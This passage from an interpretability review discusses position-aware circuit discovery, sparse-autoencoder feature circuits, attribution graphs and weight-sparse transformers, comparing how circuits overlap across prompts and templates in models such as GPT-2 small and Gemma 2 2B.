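A researcher also has to decide whether to count an edge as one part or as a separate part at each token. A model can use the same edge at every token in a prompt, and automated methods usually add up the edge's scores over all the tokens before ranking it. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can distort the ranking.

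A circuit can omit an edge because the edge's effects at different tokens cancel. If an edge scores 5 at one token and −5 at another, its total is zero and it ranks last, although it has a large effect at both. An edge can also rank too high because many small effects add up.

Haklay and colleagues measured the first problem by ranking the edges for IOI in GPT-2 small with and without cancellation between positions. The two rankings disagreed on 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, while using one rule on different samples of prompts changed only 3.9%. For the second problem, they compared ranking edges by their total effect over all positions with ranking them by their largest effect at any one position. The choice changed 17.5% of the top edges, compared with 3.6% between samples.

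Summing an edge's scores across tokens can create differences between templates of different lengths. Suppose edge a scores 3 at the last token and 0 elsewhere, while edge b scores 0.4 at every token. On a five-token prompt, b totals 2 and ranks below a. On a ten-token prompt, b totals 4 and ranks above a. A top-k cutoff between them would select a different edge for each template, even though neither edge's effect at a given token had changed.

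Summing can also hide differences. If an edge carries the identity of the first name in one template and of a later name in another, a comparison of circuits that ignores position will count it as shared.

Haklay and colleagues' position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP) scores each edge separately at each token, and also scores the connections through which a head moves information between tokens. On Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, PEAP's circuits were about as faithful as ordinary circuits that had orders of magnitude more edges. When a circuit needs thousands of edges, some of the excess may come from keeping each edge at tokens where it does nothing useful.

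Combining prompts is harder with this method because the fifth token may be a name in one sentence and a verb in another. Haklay and colleagues solve this with a schema, which divides every prompt into labelled spans. "War" in one Greater-Than prompt and "Black Plague" in another can both be labelled the subject, although the second has more words. The method adds up an edge's scores within each span and averages the totals over the prompts. A language model can write the schema. When it was also given the tokens that most affected the output, the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from human schemas.

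All the prompts must have the same spans in the same order, which makes the two name orders in IOI difficult to compare. If the spans are "subject" and "indirect object", their order differs between the two groups of prompts. If they are "first name" and "second name", their order stays fixed, but each span contains the right answer in only one of the groups. Either choice assumes something about what the model treats as the same.

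Position-aware circuits also seem sensitive to formatting. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* used PEAP to find its circuits, and new field labels changed them more than reworded instructions did. In the worst case, with only 50 edges, the new labels lowered the overlap with the original circuit to roughly the level found between different judging tasks.

### Features and attribution graphs

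Single neurons may not be the right small parts. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, which researchers call superposition. A neuron may then take part in many unrelated computations. To separate these, researchers train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as mentions of Texas.

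Feature circuits can be much smaller than neuron circuits. A survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), reports that about 100 features in Pythia-70M explain most of its behaviour on subject-verb agreement, while explaining half of it takes about 1,500 neurons.

Researchers at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in 2025 to trace how features affect one another on a single prompt. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) gives a typical procedure:

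1. Replace each MLP block with a transcoder, a network that imitates the block using sparse features. Add an error term to make up the difference on this prompt.
2. Freeze the attention patterns and the scaling factors at their values on this prompt. The remaining calculations are linear, so the direct effect of one feature on another can be computed exactly.
3. Keep the 4,096 features with the most influence on the output.
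4. Prune the graph to the smallest one that retains 80% of the influence of the nodes and 95% of the influence of the edges.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that each node in the graph is a feature at a particular layer and token, and the linear description holds only around the prompt that produced it. A researcher therefore can't simply run the graph on a prompt with different tokens, the way they could with a circuit made of heads. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph also doesn't show why a head attends where it does. On IOI, much of the known circuit directs the attention of the Name Mover Heads, so a graph of this kind would omit many of the steps that researchers disagree about.

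### How often features recur

Li and Subramani repeated their experiment on Gemma 2 2B with features from sparse autoencoders. The specificity gaps here are percentages of the model's normal accuracy on each task:

| Measure, Gemma 2 2B | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reuse | Over 90% | 9.4% | 17.3% |
| Average specificity gap | −0.2% | 29.7% | 28.3% |

Consensus circuits made from features were about a tenth the size of those made from neurons, but reuse across prompts was only slightly higher. Most of the improvement came from addition, where reuse rose from 4% to 41%. Autoencoders with four times as many features gave about the same reuse on the three tasks tested. The features missed some of the model's activity (up to 53% of the variance in one layer), which the researchers held fixed.

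At least half of the IOI prompts shared a set of 256 features, but ablating all of them left the model's accuracy at 100%. Ablating each prompt's own top 10% of features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, which makes that name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani interpret these results to mean that the shared features encode the template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

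Transfer is harder to test with features because low reuse across prompts could reflect a change in the prompt's content, a change in the mechanism, or both. If one feature represents "Mary" and another represents "Alice", changing the name changes the circuit even if the model follows the same rule.

Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, deal with this by comparing how each feature responds to several related prompts and grouping features by role. A feature's apparent role on a single prompt can be misleading. One feature in Gemma-2-2B seemed to detect the word "is" when judged only by the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". On other prompts, it was active at "is", "the" or "as", each time with the word "capital" coming next.

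They then tested the groups on prompts about cities in the 49 other states. In each prompt, they suppressed the features for the original city, state or capital and amplified the matching features from the Dallas graph. The model switched its answer to Austin for 40 of the 49 states. Random features never had this effect. The test made success easier by allowing several combinations of groups and a search for the best intervention strength. The prompts differed only in the city, so the result shows that grouped features can transfer between facts, but not that they transfer between templates.

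Two other studies compare features across prompts more directly. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces the features that let a simple classifier detect concepts such as toxicity in a model's activations. Over 100 prompts, the features that best predicted the classifier's score appeared in the graphs 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. The study concludes that the graphs share a core but differ at the periphery. However, a random feature is a weak baseline. If it appeared in 1% of the graphs, the best predictors would appear in only 6% to 21%. A feature also has to appear fairly often to be a useful predictor, so choosing the best predictors partly selects for features that recur.

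*Circuit-Diff* (2026) combines graphs for several phrasings of one fact. It adds up each feature's scores over all tokens, because the tokens differ between phrasings, and discards features whose effect changes direction. It then combines the scores from m phrasings with a power mean:

combined score = ((1/m) Σ scoreᵖ)^(1/p), summed over phrasings

With p = ½, the ranking favours features that recur across phrasings, and with p = 2, it favours features that are very active on a few. For example, a feature that scores 1 on each of four phrasings has the same ordinary average as one that scores 4 on one phrasing and 0 on the rest. Their combined scores are 1 and 0.25 with p = ½, but 1 and 2 with p = 2. By choosing p, the researcher decides in advance whether shared or phrasing-specific features come first, and the discarded features may be the ones that show a difference between phrasings.

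### Models trained with sparse weights

The methods above try to find small parts in a model that has already learned to mix them together. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, instead trained models in which most weights are zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron can read from and write to only a few places, which makes it harder to spread a concept over many neurons.

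They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a set level of performance. The nodes were single neurons and similarly small parts of attention heads and the residual stream, and each edge was a single nonzero weight. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary (dense) model that predicted text equally well. Ablating a circuit severely damaged performance on its task.

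The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects a quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

A circuit of this size can make it possible to predict precisely how the model will behave on new prompts. In another task, the model has to close a list with either one bracket or two. Gao and colleagues found that the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, then compares the average with a threshold. This method should fail on long lists. Two opening brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 50 give only 0.04, which could lead the model to close the list as if it had no nesting. The full model did make this error on longer lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

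The researchers predicted a failure that the original prompts did not contain, which is a stronger test of an explanation than high faithfulness on more of those prompts. But they examined only three circuits by hand, and chose those three because the circuits looked simple. Sparse models are also very inefficient to train and run.

### Whether sparsity merges the circuits for different templates

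Smaller circuits might result from a model using one mechanism for several templates. Wu and colleagues tested this with their single-prompt circuits for Python code, which came from the models that Gao and colleagues had released. The two tasks were closing quotation marks and distinguishing "else" from "elif". These are the average overlaps between prompts from different templates:

| Model | Overlap between templates, quotation marks | Overlap between templates, "else" and "elif" |
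|---|---|---|
| Sparse, 0.9 million nonzero weights | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Sparse, 3.7 million | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Sparse, 14.8 million | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Dense, two models | 0.37–0.38 | 0.39–0.42 |

Sparse models with fewer nonzero weights had more overlap. But the dense models had more overlap than any of the sparse models on the quotation mark task, and about as much as most of them on the other task. When Wu and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model with similar performance, the sparse one had no more overlap on either task. Also forcing many activations to zero lowered the overlap further in the model with 3.7 million nonzero weights.

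The overlap between circuits for the two different tasks also rose with sparsity, to about the level found between templates for quotation marks. Wu and colleagues note that the sparser models may be using the same parts for several purposes instead of merging their methods for one task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) also warns that a single weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. As with the MLP blocks that every task needs, more overlap between templates is weak evidence of a shared method if unrelated tasks also overlap more.

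The test provides only limited evidence about sparse models. Wu and colleagues appear to have used edges between heads and MLP blocks, while Gao and colleagues found their compact circuits among single neurons and weights. Two templates could use the same head through different weights, or different edges could carry the same few signals. The tested circuits may also have included many unnecessary edges, because they were very faithful, with errors below 2% in the models that had only sparse weights. A more direct test would find the smallest neuron-level circuit for each template and run it on the others.
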